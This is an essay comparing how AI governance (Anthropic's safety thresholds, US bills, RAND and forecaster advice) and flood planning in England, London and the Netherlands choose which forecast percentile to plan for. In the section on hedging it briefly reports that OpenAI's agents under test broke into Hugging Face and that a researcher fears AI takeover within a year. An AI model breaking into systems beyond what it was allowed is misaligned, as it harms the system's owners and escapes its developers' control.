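The standard of proof in Anthropic's rules for its own Claude models has varied. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the risk for every earlier model but could no longer do so, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. A company that acts at that stage is planning for a very early percentile, because the chance that the dangerous ability has arrived may still be small. The protections include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on access and better security, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They have drawbacks, but Anthropic can loosen them if they prove unnecessary.

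The policy that Anthropic (2026) announced in February sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if AI helps to double the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how the company came to declare the threshold met. In August Anthropic reported an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had met the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned against that view. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It explained that it had judged by its general pace of progress and by the models it expected to build, not by results from existing ones.

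The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" the doubling. Anthropic had good reason to include expectation, because benchmark results show faster progress only after the research that caused it, and the company admitted to investors that it had noticed past accelerations only after they were over. Expecting something usually means thinking it more likely than not, which would put the planning percentile near the median, later than the standard Anthropic used for weapons. The estimate can't be more precise because the company has not published which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

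Once the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans, among other steps, to record all critical AI development work, use AI to search the records for security threats, and test the alignment of its models more systematically. GovAI describes the commitment at this threshold as one to pursue goals, some of which are months or years away. Much of the protection may therefore not exist yet when the threshold is reached, and nobody outside the company can check whether the warning leaves enough time to build it.

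In its advice to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. That period has now begun, and in November Anthropic wrote that a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers did not seem close. The two milestones are different, but a government that had prepared for the single date would now be arguing about whether powerful AI had arrived.

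### Bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, American legislators had proposed three main bills on advanced AI, which the newsletter Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

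If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in the middle of 2027, those measures would begin 18 months later, around the start of 2029. In the AI Futures Project's August forecasts, that is more than a year after Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, at Halstead's median and a year before Lifland's. The group's November forecasts are earlier. The median expert on the LEAP panel, which uses a stricter definition of AGI, gives only about a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039, so by that forecast the start of 2029 is a very cautious date. An official who shares the panel's view could defend the 18 months as ordinary time to hire staff and write rules. One who shares Kokotajlo's view would want the parts that need little preparation, such as a duty to report accidents, to start on the day the bill becomes law.

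| Wording or trigger | Where it applies | Planning percentile |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably foresee" | EU Code of Practice | Unstated; each company decides |
| "Expect" | Anthropic's research threshold | Probably near the median |
| "Observe" | Anthropic's research threshold | None; the company acts after arrival |
| Cannot rule out | Anthropic's weapons safeguards in 2025 | Very early |
| 18 months after passage | SAFE AI Act draft | From very early to beyond the median, depending on the forecaster |

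The percentiles in the table are inferences from the wording. None of the authors gives one.

### RAND's advice

In their RAND study, Sarma and colleagues recommend different timing for different kinds of policy. Security measures "should assume the shorter of plausible timelines", because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building a testing system too early. Governments can base measures to help workers on effects they observe, such as job losses and falling wages. Support for research and training should continue whatever the forecast.

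Their security advice also includes responding when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability. A government can do this and still plan for an early date if it builds the testing laboratory in time for that date and imposes restrictions only when the laboratory finds such a capability. Similarly, Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work. Governments can therefore wait for observed effects before making payments to workers, but they need to set up the payment systems beforehand. If AI automated a broad range of office work within a year or two, even those systems might not be enough.

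The main difficulty is deciding how early a date to plan for, because advice to assume "shorter" timelines doesn't say how much shorter. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues concede that in that case much of the preparation they recommend would not be ready in time. They also warn that the argument from unequal costs can justify almost any spending. Suppose that opening the testing laboratory at the start of 2028 instead of 2029 costs $50 million, and that the invented forecast gives a 7% chance of arrival during 2028. Opening early is worthwhile on average only if arrival without a laboratory would cause more than about $700 million of avoidable harm ($50 million ÷ 0.07). That claim can be tested, and it may well be true. But if someone calls the harm catastrophic and declines to estimate it, the argument can justify any spending,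 however unlikely early arrival is.

They also want governments to reassess their plans at stated points, for example when AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. At the current pace, METR's public figure of 27 hours would reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months. Yet they advise against letting these points trigger a response automatically, noting that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable without dramatic changes in policy. That history could equally support automatic responses, because if governments tend to do nothing when a milestone passes, they may respond only when they have agreed to in advance.

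### Hedging and the argument from leverage

In his essay for Forethought, Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may have moved from hedging to betting on early arrival.

Ord gives two reasons for keeping some effort on later dates. First, the world will have changed, so rules that depend on present-day details will work badly. If AI transforms the world in 2035, a different president will be in office, today's leading companies may have failed, and American chip export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Second, slow projects can achieve a great deal if they have time. In 2009 Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their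 income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would probably be in time. He wrote this before METR's November report.

The contrary view is that most effort belongs on early arrival because effort counts for more there. Fewer people will have prepared, present knowledge of the technology will still apply, and if AI comes late, others will have years to do the work with better information. Economists would call this an argument about marginal returns, and a simple model shows how strong the claim has to be. Divide a budget between work that helps only if AI arrives early and work that helps only if it arrives late. Let p be the chance of early arrival, and let L be the leverage, meaning how many times more good the same effort does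 in the early case. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the best share for early arrival is

pL / (pL + 1 − p)

If AI has a 10% chance of arriving early and effort is worth the same in either case (a leverage of 1), the early case gets 10% of the budget. Leverage of 3 raises that share to 25%, and the early case gets more than half only if leverage exceeds 9. With a 26% chance of early arrival, leverage of about 3 is enough. Putting "most effort on short timelines" can therefore be right, but its supporters have to defend a particular leverage ratio, and nobody has measured one. Leverage could be below 1 if AI arrives too soon for anything useful to be finished.

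Jurkovic's advice in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) hardly depends on the extra leverage, because his forecast is so early. Writing a week after METR's report, he suggested a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. He argues that in many of the futures where the leading company fails to make its AI safe, only a pause or a severe slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months would prevent catastrophe. He therefore advises people without technical skills to drop projects that pay off later and press AI companies or the government of California for a slowdown. He would have them lobby Congress and the White House too, but only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks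 AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause, though Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

Planning on such a short horizon is difficult because the horizon often changes. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic advised readers to plan around a median of 2027 for AGI. In February 2026 he moved that median to the end of 2029 and called his predictions for 2025 "a bit too bullish". Nine months later he was writing about a one-year horizon. Each revision followed the evidence, but a ministry that based its plans on his forecasts would have rewritten them twice in 2026.

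A campaigner can neglect late arrival more safely than a government can. One person can reasonably specialise in the next 12 months because other people are covering the next 12 years. A government accounts for a large share of society's preparation for AI, and if it neglects late arrival, private groups may not fill the gap. A pause also needs a later percentile than the campaign for it, because a pause would delay any benefits from AI for as long as it lasted.

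### What early regulation costs

Regulating too early can also do harm that a simple comparison of early and late dates misses. For example, legislators set the EU threshold when few models existed, and companies, lawyers and guidance drafters then organised their work around it. The Commission can change the threshold, but until it does, officials may use their limited time on models that are no longer near the frontier. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* allows small companies simpler procedures to lighten their burden.

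A false alarm can also damage credibility. Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because many people who heard of *AI 2027* took it for a firm prediction. If the year passes uneventfully, they may dismiss the next warning. A regulator who imposed heavy rules for an early date that proved uneventful could find it harder to obtain powers later, when the danger was real. This is a reason to use an early percentile for preparations that attract little attention and a later one for measures that depend on public patience.

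The most common argument for delaying AI rules is that governments should learn more first. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, instead supports caution in adopting the technology. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be capable of causing a disaster, and businesses that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. Because society learns about the danger over time, the best course is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later, as fears recede. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's benefits, a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption.

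The learning works by Bayes' rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a disaster about once every two years. After two years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after four years to about 3%. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk of wider use, so waiting has value when adoption is hard to undo.

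The same logic can support waiting to regulate if the rule is what's hard to undo. So the disagreement is about which mistake a government could more easily reverse. A hospital that has rebuilt its work around an AI system can't quickly return to its old methods. A temporary limit on AI use in risky sectors is easier to lift, although limits can outlast their purpose.

The model fits AI imperfectly. Two uneventful years are evidence about the technology in use at the time, but companies now replace their best models every few months, so part of the learning has to start again. Acemoglu and Lensman also study adoption by businesses, whereas the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was still testing, so slower adoption would not have prevented it.

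### Resilience instead of a date

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy and would rather not plan around an arrival date. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve fast. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to limit harm and recover from it whatever its cause. That includes stronger computer security, better protection against pandemics, and reporting of AI accidents so that officials learn sooner. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, partly because a failure or theft at one of them would then do more damage.

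This advice has an advantage over the others because most of it would be useful even if AI stalled tomorrow. It overlaps with the RAND study, in which Sarma and colleagues rank technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems among the measures worth having in any future. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, similarly argues that public bodies need rules that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. He cites scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose analysts declined to assign them probabilities. Advocates of resilience and of the more urgent positions therefore disagree mainly about restrictions, since almost all of them would pay for the testing laboratory.

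Critics reply that resilience only works if a harm leaves time to recover. If an AI system could cause a catastrophe within days, society would have to rely on the defences it already had. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such sudden harm is likely, but that is also a judgement about timing.

Building resilience takes lead time, as do the emergency powers that Mengesha and colleagues rated. Suppose a government starts a ten-year programme at the beginning of 2027 to replace the old computer systems in its hospitals and power grids, and works at a steady pace. Under the invented forecast, it will have replaced a fifth of them by the 10th-percentile date and half by the median. To replace half by the 10th-percentile date, it would need to work two and a half times as fast.

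## Flood planning in England: percentiles for buildings, staged defences for London

Most writers of AI rules don't state their planning percentile, but England's Environment Agency publishes the ones it uses for floods. The Agency runs major flood defences and advises councils on building in places that may flood. It tells developers how much worse floods could become during a building's lifetime and gives the percentile behind each figure. For London, where a flood would be a national disaster and a new barrier takes decades to build, it instead has a staged plan, with each stage tied to a water level. This lets it act now without settling how fast the sea will rise.

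### Percentiles for new buildings

A developer who wants to build near a river starts with a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. They then raise its peak flow by a percentage, the climate change allowance, to cover heavier rain later in the century. The calculation therefore uses two probabilities, the 1% chance of the flood in a single year and the percentile for how far the climate may shift over decades.

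The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments*, the guidance now in force, sets these percentiles:

| Hazard | What the planner is assessing | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| River flow | Most buildings, including homes | 50th |
| River flow | Essential infrastructure, such as power stations | 70th |
| River flow | A "credible maximum" for major projects | 95th |
| Sea level | All development | 70th and 95th |
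| Sea level | A "credible maximum" for major projects | H++, which has no percentile |

H++ is the British extreme sea-level scenario, a rise of 1.9 metres by 2100 that scientists think is unlikely but cannot rule out. The Environment Agency may want large projects, such as new harbours and new towns, tested against it. This sensitivity test shows whether a site could be adapted if the sea rose that far, but the developer does not have to build for that rise.

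The allowance for heavy rainfall depends on how long a building is expected to last. Designers use the highest allowance for any building that will stand beyond 2100, which includes new homes because the Agency assumes a home lasts at least a century. A building whose expected lifetime ends between 2061 and 2100 needs only the central allowance.

These are the sea-level figures for south-east England, which planners also use for London:

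| Allowance | 2000–2035 | 2036–2065 | 2066–2095 | 2096–2125 | Total by 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70th percentile | 200 mm | 261 mm | 348 mm | 393 mm | 1.20 m |
| 95th percentile | 242 mm | 339 mm | 474 mm | 546 mm | 1.60 m |

The rows differ by 40 centimetres, or about 22 years, since the sea would pass 1.20 metres around 2103 on the 95th-percentile path. By 2100 the lower path reaches about 0.87 metres and the 95th-percentile path about 1.15 metres, and H++ is 75 centimetres above the 95th percentile.

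The Agency gives both figures because the right response depends on the site. It wants planners to consider how deep and fast the water would be, who would be in the building, and whether there is space to add protection later. For example, a developer could set houses back from the water to leave room for a future council to raise the defences.

A published percentile is easy to apply and check. A developer types a postcode into a map and reads off the river allowance, and the Agency can see at once if the application uses a different one. Councils make the final decision, but Kay, Rudd and colleagues report in *Climate change and peak river flows* that more than 96% of planning decisions followed the Agency's flood advice in the year to March 2024. The reason for using the 70th percentile for essential infrastructure, rather than the 80th, is less clear. The Agency's published reasons don't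 compare the cost of a flooded power station with the cost of a higher wall, a comparison Dutch engineers use to set their standards.

### Why the river percentile fell in 2021

The percentiles for rivers used to be higher. The Environment Agency's *Flood risk assessments* (2016) required anyone planning homes in an area at high risk of river flooding to assess both the 70th and 90th percentiles, and required essential infrastructure there to use the 90th. Since July 2021, the percentiles have been the 50th for homes and the 70th for essential infrastructure.

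The difference between percentiles can be large because the distribution is skewed. For rivers in the South East district late this century, the 2016 allowances for increased peak flow were 35% at the 50th percentile, 45% at the 70th and 105% at the 90th. A river that now peaks at 400 cubic metres a second would peak at 540, 580 or 820. Moving from the 50th to the 70th percentile adds 40 cubic metres a second, and moving from the 70th to the 90th adds 240, six times as much.

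The Environment Agency's *Climate change and fluvial flood peaks supplementary report* (2023) gives the reasons for the new approach, the first of which was better local information. Hydrologists had used national climate projections released in 2018 to estimate future peak flows for each square kilometre of the larger rivers. They found that the averages the Agency had been using for whole river basins hid a lot of variation. In many places the local figure was at least 10% above the basin's average. The Agency therefore switched to smaller areas, with up to 16 in a basin. It considered using the square-kilometre figures directly but decided against it, partly because neighbouring sites could have ended up with very different allowances, leading to time-consuming disputes.

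The other main reason was that the Agency regarded the 50th percentile of RCP8.5 as precautionary already, with some margin for places where the local figure is high. It took all its new river percentiles from RCP8.5, the highest of the four emissions paths that the hydrologists modelled. The middle projection on that path was the closest available match for 4°C of warming by 2100, and the Agency cited a United Nations estimate that the world was heading for 3°C and possibly 4°C. Foley (2021), then the Agency's director of flood strategy, presented the new allowances in *Managing flood risk in the face of a changing climate* as part of a national strategy of preparing for 2°C while planning for higher scenarios such as 4°C.

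The percentile fell from the 90th to the 50th, which would have reduced protection unless the underlying projections had risen enough to compensate. They probably had not, because the Environment Agency's *Climate change and fluvial flood peaks report* found that the new projections gave regional changes similar to those in the old guidance. The allowance for many homes is therefore likely to have shrunk. Readers would not guess this from the statement that England "plans for 4°C", though the percentile change alone might make the decision seem more reckless than it was.

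### What the percentile measures

In 2016 the Agency told planners that an allowance at the 70th percentile had a 70% chance of being enough. It now tells them only that 30% of the projections in the range exceed the allowance.

The newer wording is right, because these percentiles rank model results and all the results assume the same emissions. They leave out the chance that the world follows a different path. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has a 20% chance of following the high path, and that on lower paths only 15% of projections exceed the allowance. The chance of a bigger increase than the allowance covers is then

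(0.2 × 0.5) + (0.8 × 0.15) = 22%

The allowance labelled "50th percentile" would really be near the 78th.

Other errors push the opposite way. For example, Palmer and colleagues warned that the models may understate Antarctic ice loss. Cautious planners especially need to know about the tails, but van de Wal, Nicholls and Behar (2022) describe them as "poorly defined by existing models" in *A High-End Estimate of Sea Level Rise for Practitioners*. A planner can't assume that the high emissions path and any understated ice loss cancel out. The AI Futures Project's dates are similarly conditional, since they assume that nobody slows AI down.

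### California's extreme scenario

California's 2018 sea-level guidance matched each projection to how much risk a project could bear, and used the far tail for projects that could bear little. For San Francisco in 2100, under high emissions, it gave 3.4 feet (1.0 metre) for projects that could tolerate some flooding. For projects that could tolerate less, it gave 6.9 feet (2.1 metres), which had a 1-in-200 chance in the models. For those that could tolerate almost none, it gave an extreme scenario of 10.2 feet (3.1 metres) with no probability attached.

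The California Ocean Protection Council (2024) adopted new guidance in June 2024 that projects nearly a foot of sea-level rise by 2050 and up to twelve feet by 2150. Five scenarios replaced the old set, and the highest reaches 6.6 feet (2.0 metres) in 2100 as a statewide average. The most extreme figure for 2100 thus dropped by about a third in six years, from 10.2 feet. If the highest scenario rose in a straight line between 2100 and 2150, the sea would reach 10.2 feet in the 2130s, more than thirty years later than the earlier guidance had told planners to consider.

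The old scenario affected planning in the meantime because state law requires coastal planners to use the "best available science", and many default to the state's guidance. CSAC's *Public Comment Period Open for Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024), a bulletin from the association of California's county governments, said the extreme scenario had caused "considerable challenges" for coastal planning. It welcomed the revision, which it attributed to improved science. A county that refused permits or moved a road because of the 10-foot figure acted on a number the state later withdrew.

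Revisions like this are frequent. The California Ocean Protection Council's *Sea Level Rise Guidance* (2024) was the fourth version since 2010, and a house built on that coast could easily outlast ten versions. Each change also affects other agencies. The California Coastal Commission, which regulates building on the coast, adopted its own guidance in 2015 and updated it in 2018 after the state's figures changed (Huckelbridge, Prahler and Ducklow, *Briefing and possible action on recommended updates to the California Coastal Commission*, 2024). It updated the guidance again in November 2024.

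England keeps its extreme scenario, H++, out of the basic design, which limits the disruption if scientists revise it. Developers would have to repeat a test, but the 70th and 95th percentiles used to design most buildings would not change.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. Cautious flood planners prepare for high sea levels without knowing the most that the sea could rise, whereas cautious AI planners prepare for early arrival, which cannot be earlier than today. That limit may be another reason why the AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree so little at the 10th percentile. A regulator who asks how capable AI could be on a fixed date has the same problem as flood planners, because capability has no obvious ceiling.

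### London's plan in stages

The greatest flood danger to London is a storm tide, when a storm in the North Sea pushes extra water up the Thames at high tide. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in east London, closes when forecasters expect one. Together with several smaller barriers and 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, it protects 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The Barrier can hold back a storm tide that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year, but that protection weakens as the sea rises.

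Work on a long-term plan, Thames Estuary 2100, began in 2002, and the government approved it in 2012. Its planners assumed 90 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2100 but designed the plan to adapt to as much as 2.7 metres. Experts had earlier put the worst case at 4.2 metres by adding together the largest plausible contribution from every source of high water, without asking whether all of them could happen at once. In 2008 the Met Office, Britain's weather and climate service, cut the figure to 2.7 metres, partly because it found that storm surges in the North Sea were less likely to worsen than it had thought. The 4.2 and 2.7 metre figures describe the rise in the highest water levels during storms, so they are not directly comparable with the 1.9 metres of H++, which describes average sea level.

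Cutting the extreme estimate from 4.2 metres to 2.7 did not change what London had to do first. Every route through the plan began with maintaining and raising the existing walls, and the routes separated only once the sea had risen by more than half a metre. Planners using either estimate could have done the same work for the first decades. With such a plan, an extreme estimate can be badly wrong without ruining the outcome, provided that someone corrects it before the routes divide.

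The Agency keeps this flexibility by fixing the heights of the defences and letting the construction dates change. If the sea rises faster than expected, engineers build the same wall sooner.

### From a measurement to a decision date

Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, explain how the planners turn a height into a date. The walls upstream of the Barrier are a good example:

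1. Choose something measurable that shows the problem growing. Here it is the number of times the Barrier closes each year, which will increase as ordinary high tides get higher.
2. Find the threshold at which the defence stops doing its job. The Agency has set this at an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and would hold up shipping.
3. Choose the work that solves the problem. Raising the upstream walls by half a metre lets higher tides pass through safely, so the Barrier can stay open more often.
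4. Estimate the lead time for planning and building the walls.
5. Project the measurement forward to the date when it crosses the threshold, then subtract the lead time. The result is the decision point, the last date on which to commit to the work.

The projection in the last step is uncertain, so the planners draw a band around it. They find the date when the fastest rise in the band would cross the threshold, then subtract the lead time to get the decision point. Suppose a defence fails when the sea has risen 0.9 metres and takes 30 years to replace. On the Agency's 95th-percentile figures for the south-east, the sea reaches that height around 2085, so the decision is due in 2055. On the 70th-percentile figures, it does so around 2102, and the decision can wait until 2072. The engineers still have to choose how cautious to be, but they choose a percentile for one decision at a time and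 can revise it until that decision is due.

Small changes in the forecast can move these dates a long way. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008) illustrated this by supposing that storm tides and average sea levels rose faster than the plan assumed. This moved the decision to raise the downstream walls from 2030 to 2015, and the decision to build a barrage, a permanent dam with locks for ships, from 2120 to 2090.

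The Agency tracks ten indicators:

- average sea level
- extreme water levels
- river flows
- the condition of the defences
- the operation of the Barrier
- the people and property at risk
- erosion and deposition of sediment
- wildlife habitat
- the social, cultural and commercial value of the river
- attitudes to flood risk

The first seven indicators help set the programme of defence works. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes a cycle in which staff check the indicators every five years and revise the plan every ten.

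### What the reviews changed

The first check, a five-year review completed in 2016, changed no dates. The Environment Agency's summary of it, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), reported that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan projected. Storm surges, river flows and Barrier closures showed no trend. The Barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013 to 2014, which matched the Agency's limit for an average year, but the cause was record rainfall. It closed no more than 24 times in any other year up to mid-2020. If a single bad year had been enough to trigger the next stage, the Agency would have begun raising the walls because of one unusually wet winter.

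The second check, the ten-year monitoring review, led to bigger changes. Also published as the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), it found that the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018 but 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. It replaced the planners' 90 centimetres with 1.15 metres, the highest of the new national projections and their 95th percentile under the highest emissions path. The plan's deadlines are therefore now based on the cautious end of the forecast.

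The update that followed in 2023 set new dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* compares with the old ones:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose how to upgrade or replace the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise the walls upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Have the upgraded or new barrier working | 2070 | 2070 |
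| Raise the upstream walls again | 2100 | 2090 |

The deadline for the upstream walls moved forward by 15 years. The monitoring review had expected this because of the higher projection and a new, higher estimate of today's spring tides. The Agency also brought the Barrier decision forward, but to leave enough time for planning and approval. The new barrier still has to be working by 2070, so the Agency in effect raised its estimate of the lead time from 20 years to 30. It also raised the planning time for the downstream walls from 5 years to between 10 and 15, so planning for the 2040 deadline has to start by 2030 at the latest. Some of the planners' largest corrections came from underestimating how long approval and construction take.

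### Keeping seven options open

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* finds that four of the seven options for the Barrier have very similar balances of cost and benefit: upgrading the present barrier, upgrading it and adding flood storage areas, and building a new barrier at either of two sites downstream. The other three include locks and a second set of gates, which the Agency cannot justify on current projections, although it expects London to need them by about 2120.

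The similarity between the options is a good reason to wait. If they are nearly equal today, choosing early gains little, and another decade of evidence may show which is better. But until the Agency chooses, it needs rights to land for every option, and it has marked out areas of interest of four and seven square kilometres beside a stretch of river where land is in great demand.

In the consultation that the Environment Agency (2023) summarised, one council warned that development could remove good options before the Agency next reviews them in 2030, leaving worse or more expensive ones. Another respondent wanted nothing ruled out in 2030 because an option that looked poor then might be affordable by 2040. The Agency replied that it would assess all options more thoroughly by 2030 and might decide before 2040.

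### Where a staged plan can fail

A trigger helps only if the measurement changes early enough, and sea level may not. In the Agency's south-east figures, the 70th- and 95th-percentile paths are 40 centimetres apart in 2125 but only 5 or 6 centimetres apart in 2040, when the Barrier decision is due. Normal variation between years could hide much of that gap. The 2021 review had the same difficulty, because the measured rise was similar to both the plan's original projection and the highest of the new ones. In 2040 officials will therefore have to rely mostly on projections, since tide gauge readings will be enough to rule out only the more extreme ones.

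Ramsbottom and Reeder warned from the start that monitoring might not detect changes until it was too late to respond. They wanted the planners to stay in close contact with climate scientists, who might notice problems in the ice sheets before they affected the Thames. They also suggested doing some of the design work early to shorten the lead time.

The plan also depends on someone acting when a trigger is reached. The Agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences along the estuary, or 39% of their length, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. In London, an 1879 act lets the Agency carry out work that an owner neglects and recover the cost. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners maintain their defences. When the Agency consulted on raising the walls, 20 of the 48 respondents supported the proposal as it stood, 23 wanted changes and 5 opposed it. Respondents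 asked who would pay, whether it was fair to charge riverside owners and what powers the Agency would use. In response, the Agency promised an investment strategy covering funding and legal responsibilities by 2025, more than a decade after the government approved the plan.

One indicator, the share of defences in the required condition, has already fallen below its 98% target, from 98.6% at the five-year review to 97.5% at the ten-year review. The Agency responded by putting its own substandard defences first in its repair programme, but it could only undertake to work with the owners of the others. The shortfall is small and does not mean that the defences are unsafe, but it shows that responding to an indicator is harder when other people own the defences.

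London also had advantages that few other places have. Engineers had built the Barrier with decades of protection to spare, so planners had time to watch and learn. Raising the existing walls was worth the money under almost any forecast, and most of the danger came from the rising sea. A government without a first step that is useful in every future would find it much harder to put off the expensive choice, and an AI regulator would have far less time to study a measurement that can grow tenfold in a year.

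### The proposal to update H++

H++ is now out of date. Scientists developed it for the 2009 national climate projections, and it stops at 2100, although the Agency's other sea level allowances run to 2125. *A New Framework to Explore High-End Sea Level Rise for the UK* (Weeks, Allison and colleagues, 2025) proposes a replacement that takes account of newer research on how ice sheets could become unstable. The team comes mainly from the Met Office and the Environment Agency, but the proposal is not the Agency's official position, and the guidance still uses 1.9 metres.

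They would replace the single number with a process. A planner first tests a decision against one extreme "storyline", a physically plausible account of how the sea might rise, with figures for each place and year up to 2300. The planner can stop there if the decision holds up, and otherwise compares the options and the possible damage across a wider library of storylines. This process requires no probabilities, which is useful because scientists cannot measure how likely the most extreme rises are. The planner must still decide how much to spend on preparing for a rise that might never happen. Arnell (2025), in *High‐Impact Low‐Likelihood Climate Scenarios for Risk Assessment in the UK*, notes that planners have used extreme scenarios for sea level but have few that they can apply to other unlikely climate disasters.

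The team also tried out the storylines as a game, which Sidik describes in *A New Way for Coastal Planners to Explore the Costs*. Consultants, coastal managers and climate advisers ran an invented British city while the organisers revealed an extreme rise in sea level one step at a time. The players had to work with their earlier decisions, so they practised working out what they could still do after building the wrong thing, a problem that a table of percentiles doesn't show.

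In the new storyline, the sea rises at all four UK capital cities by more than 1 metre by 2100, more than 4 metres by 2150 and more than 15 metres by 2300. The figure for 2100 is a minimum across the four cities, so it is compatible with an extreme of 1.9 metres or more, and Sidik reports that recent evidence makes rises above 1.9 metres by 2100 plausible. The bigger change comes after 2100. A rise from 1 metre to 4 in fifty years would average 60 millimetres a year, more than three times the fastest rate in the Agency's allowances for the south-east.

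In this storyline, the sea rises by more than 100 millimetres a year at its fastest. The Thames plan allows 30 years between choosing a barrier and having it in use. If the sea rose at that rate for all 30 years, it would rise by more than 3 metres, which exceeds the 2.7 metres that the whole plan can adapt to. Officials who waited for tide gauges to confirm the danger would act too late.

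## Dutch dikes: choosing a height by expected cost

Since the 1950s, Dutch engineers have weighed the cost of a higher dike against the cost of a flood. They calculate the height that minimizes the total cost of dikes and flood losses, and that height determines the planning percentile.

A storm surge on 1 February 1953 prompted the work. It broke the dikes of the south-western Netherlands in 67 places, killed 1,836 people and did damage worth about a tenth of the country's annual output. At Hook of Holland, on the coast near Rotterdam, the water reached 3.85 metres above the Dutch reference level, more than half a metre above the previous record.

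Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built each dike to withstand the highest flood yet seen there. In 1939 the engineer Pieter Wemelsfelder plotted fifty years of high tides and found that each equal increase in height cut the frequency of tides reaching it by the same proportion, with no sign of a maximum, so any dike has some chance of failing. Officials also knew that many dikes were too low even by older standards. *The development of the Dutch Flood safety strategy* (Voorendt, 2015) reports that a secret government document of 1946 listed almost 60 kilometres of substandard dike in the province of Zeeland alone. Within three weeks of the flood the government had appointed a Delta Committee, and its advisers asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be.

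### Van Dantzig's calculation

In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, van Dantzig (1956) treated the question as one of insurance. Raising a dike by h metres costs k for each metre. It lowers the yearly chance of a flood from p₀ to

p = p₀ · exp(−αh)

where α measures how quickly floods become rarer with height. A flood costs V, so the expected loss is pV each year. A fund that earns interest at a rate δ and has to pay out pV every year for ever needs pV/δ today. The total cost is therefore

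kh + p₀ · exp(−αh) · V/δ

Another metre costs k and saves expected losses at the rate αpV/δ. It pays to keep building until the two are equal, which happens when the yearly chance of a flood is

p* = kδ/(αV)

The result does not depend on the starting risk p₀. A region with poor dikes has to build more than a region with good ones, but if their costs are the same, both should end up equally safe. The rate δ is the interest rate minus the growth rate of the wealth behind the dike, because a later flood would destroy more wealth.

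TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a textbook chapter, gives the committee's figures for South Holland. A flood would destroy property worth 24.2 billion guilders, each metre of added dike height cost 40.1 million, the reduced interest rate was 1.5%, and α was about 3 per metre, so 76 centimetres of extra height made a flood ten times rarer. The formula gives a best flood probability of 0.0000082 a year, which the committee's report rounded to 1 in 125,000. On the textbook's curve, that probability requires a dike 5.83 metres high. The existing dikes were 3.25 metres high and had about a 2% chance of flooding each year. Raising them would cost about 210 million guilders, including 110 million in fixed costs, and would cut the present value of expected losses from about 32 billion guilders to 13 million.

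Almost any estimate of the inputs would have justified a large increase in height. The best height also changes little when an input is wrong, because it depends on the logarithm of the costs. Doubling the value of the property adds only 23 centimetres, and multiplying it by ten adds 76.

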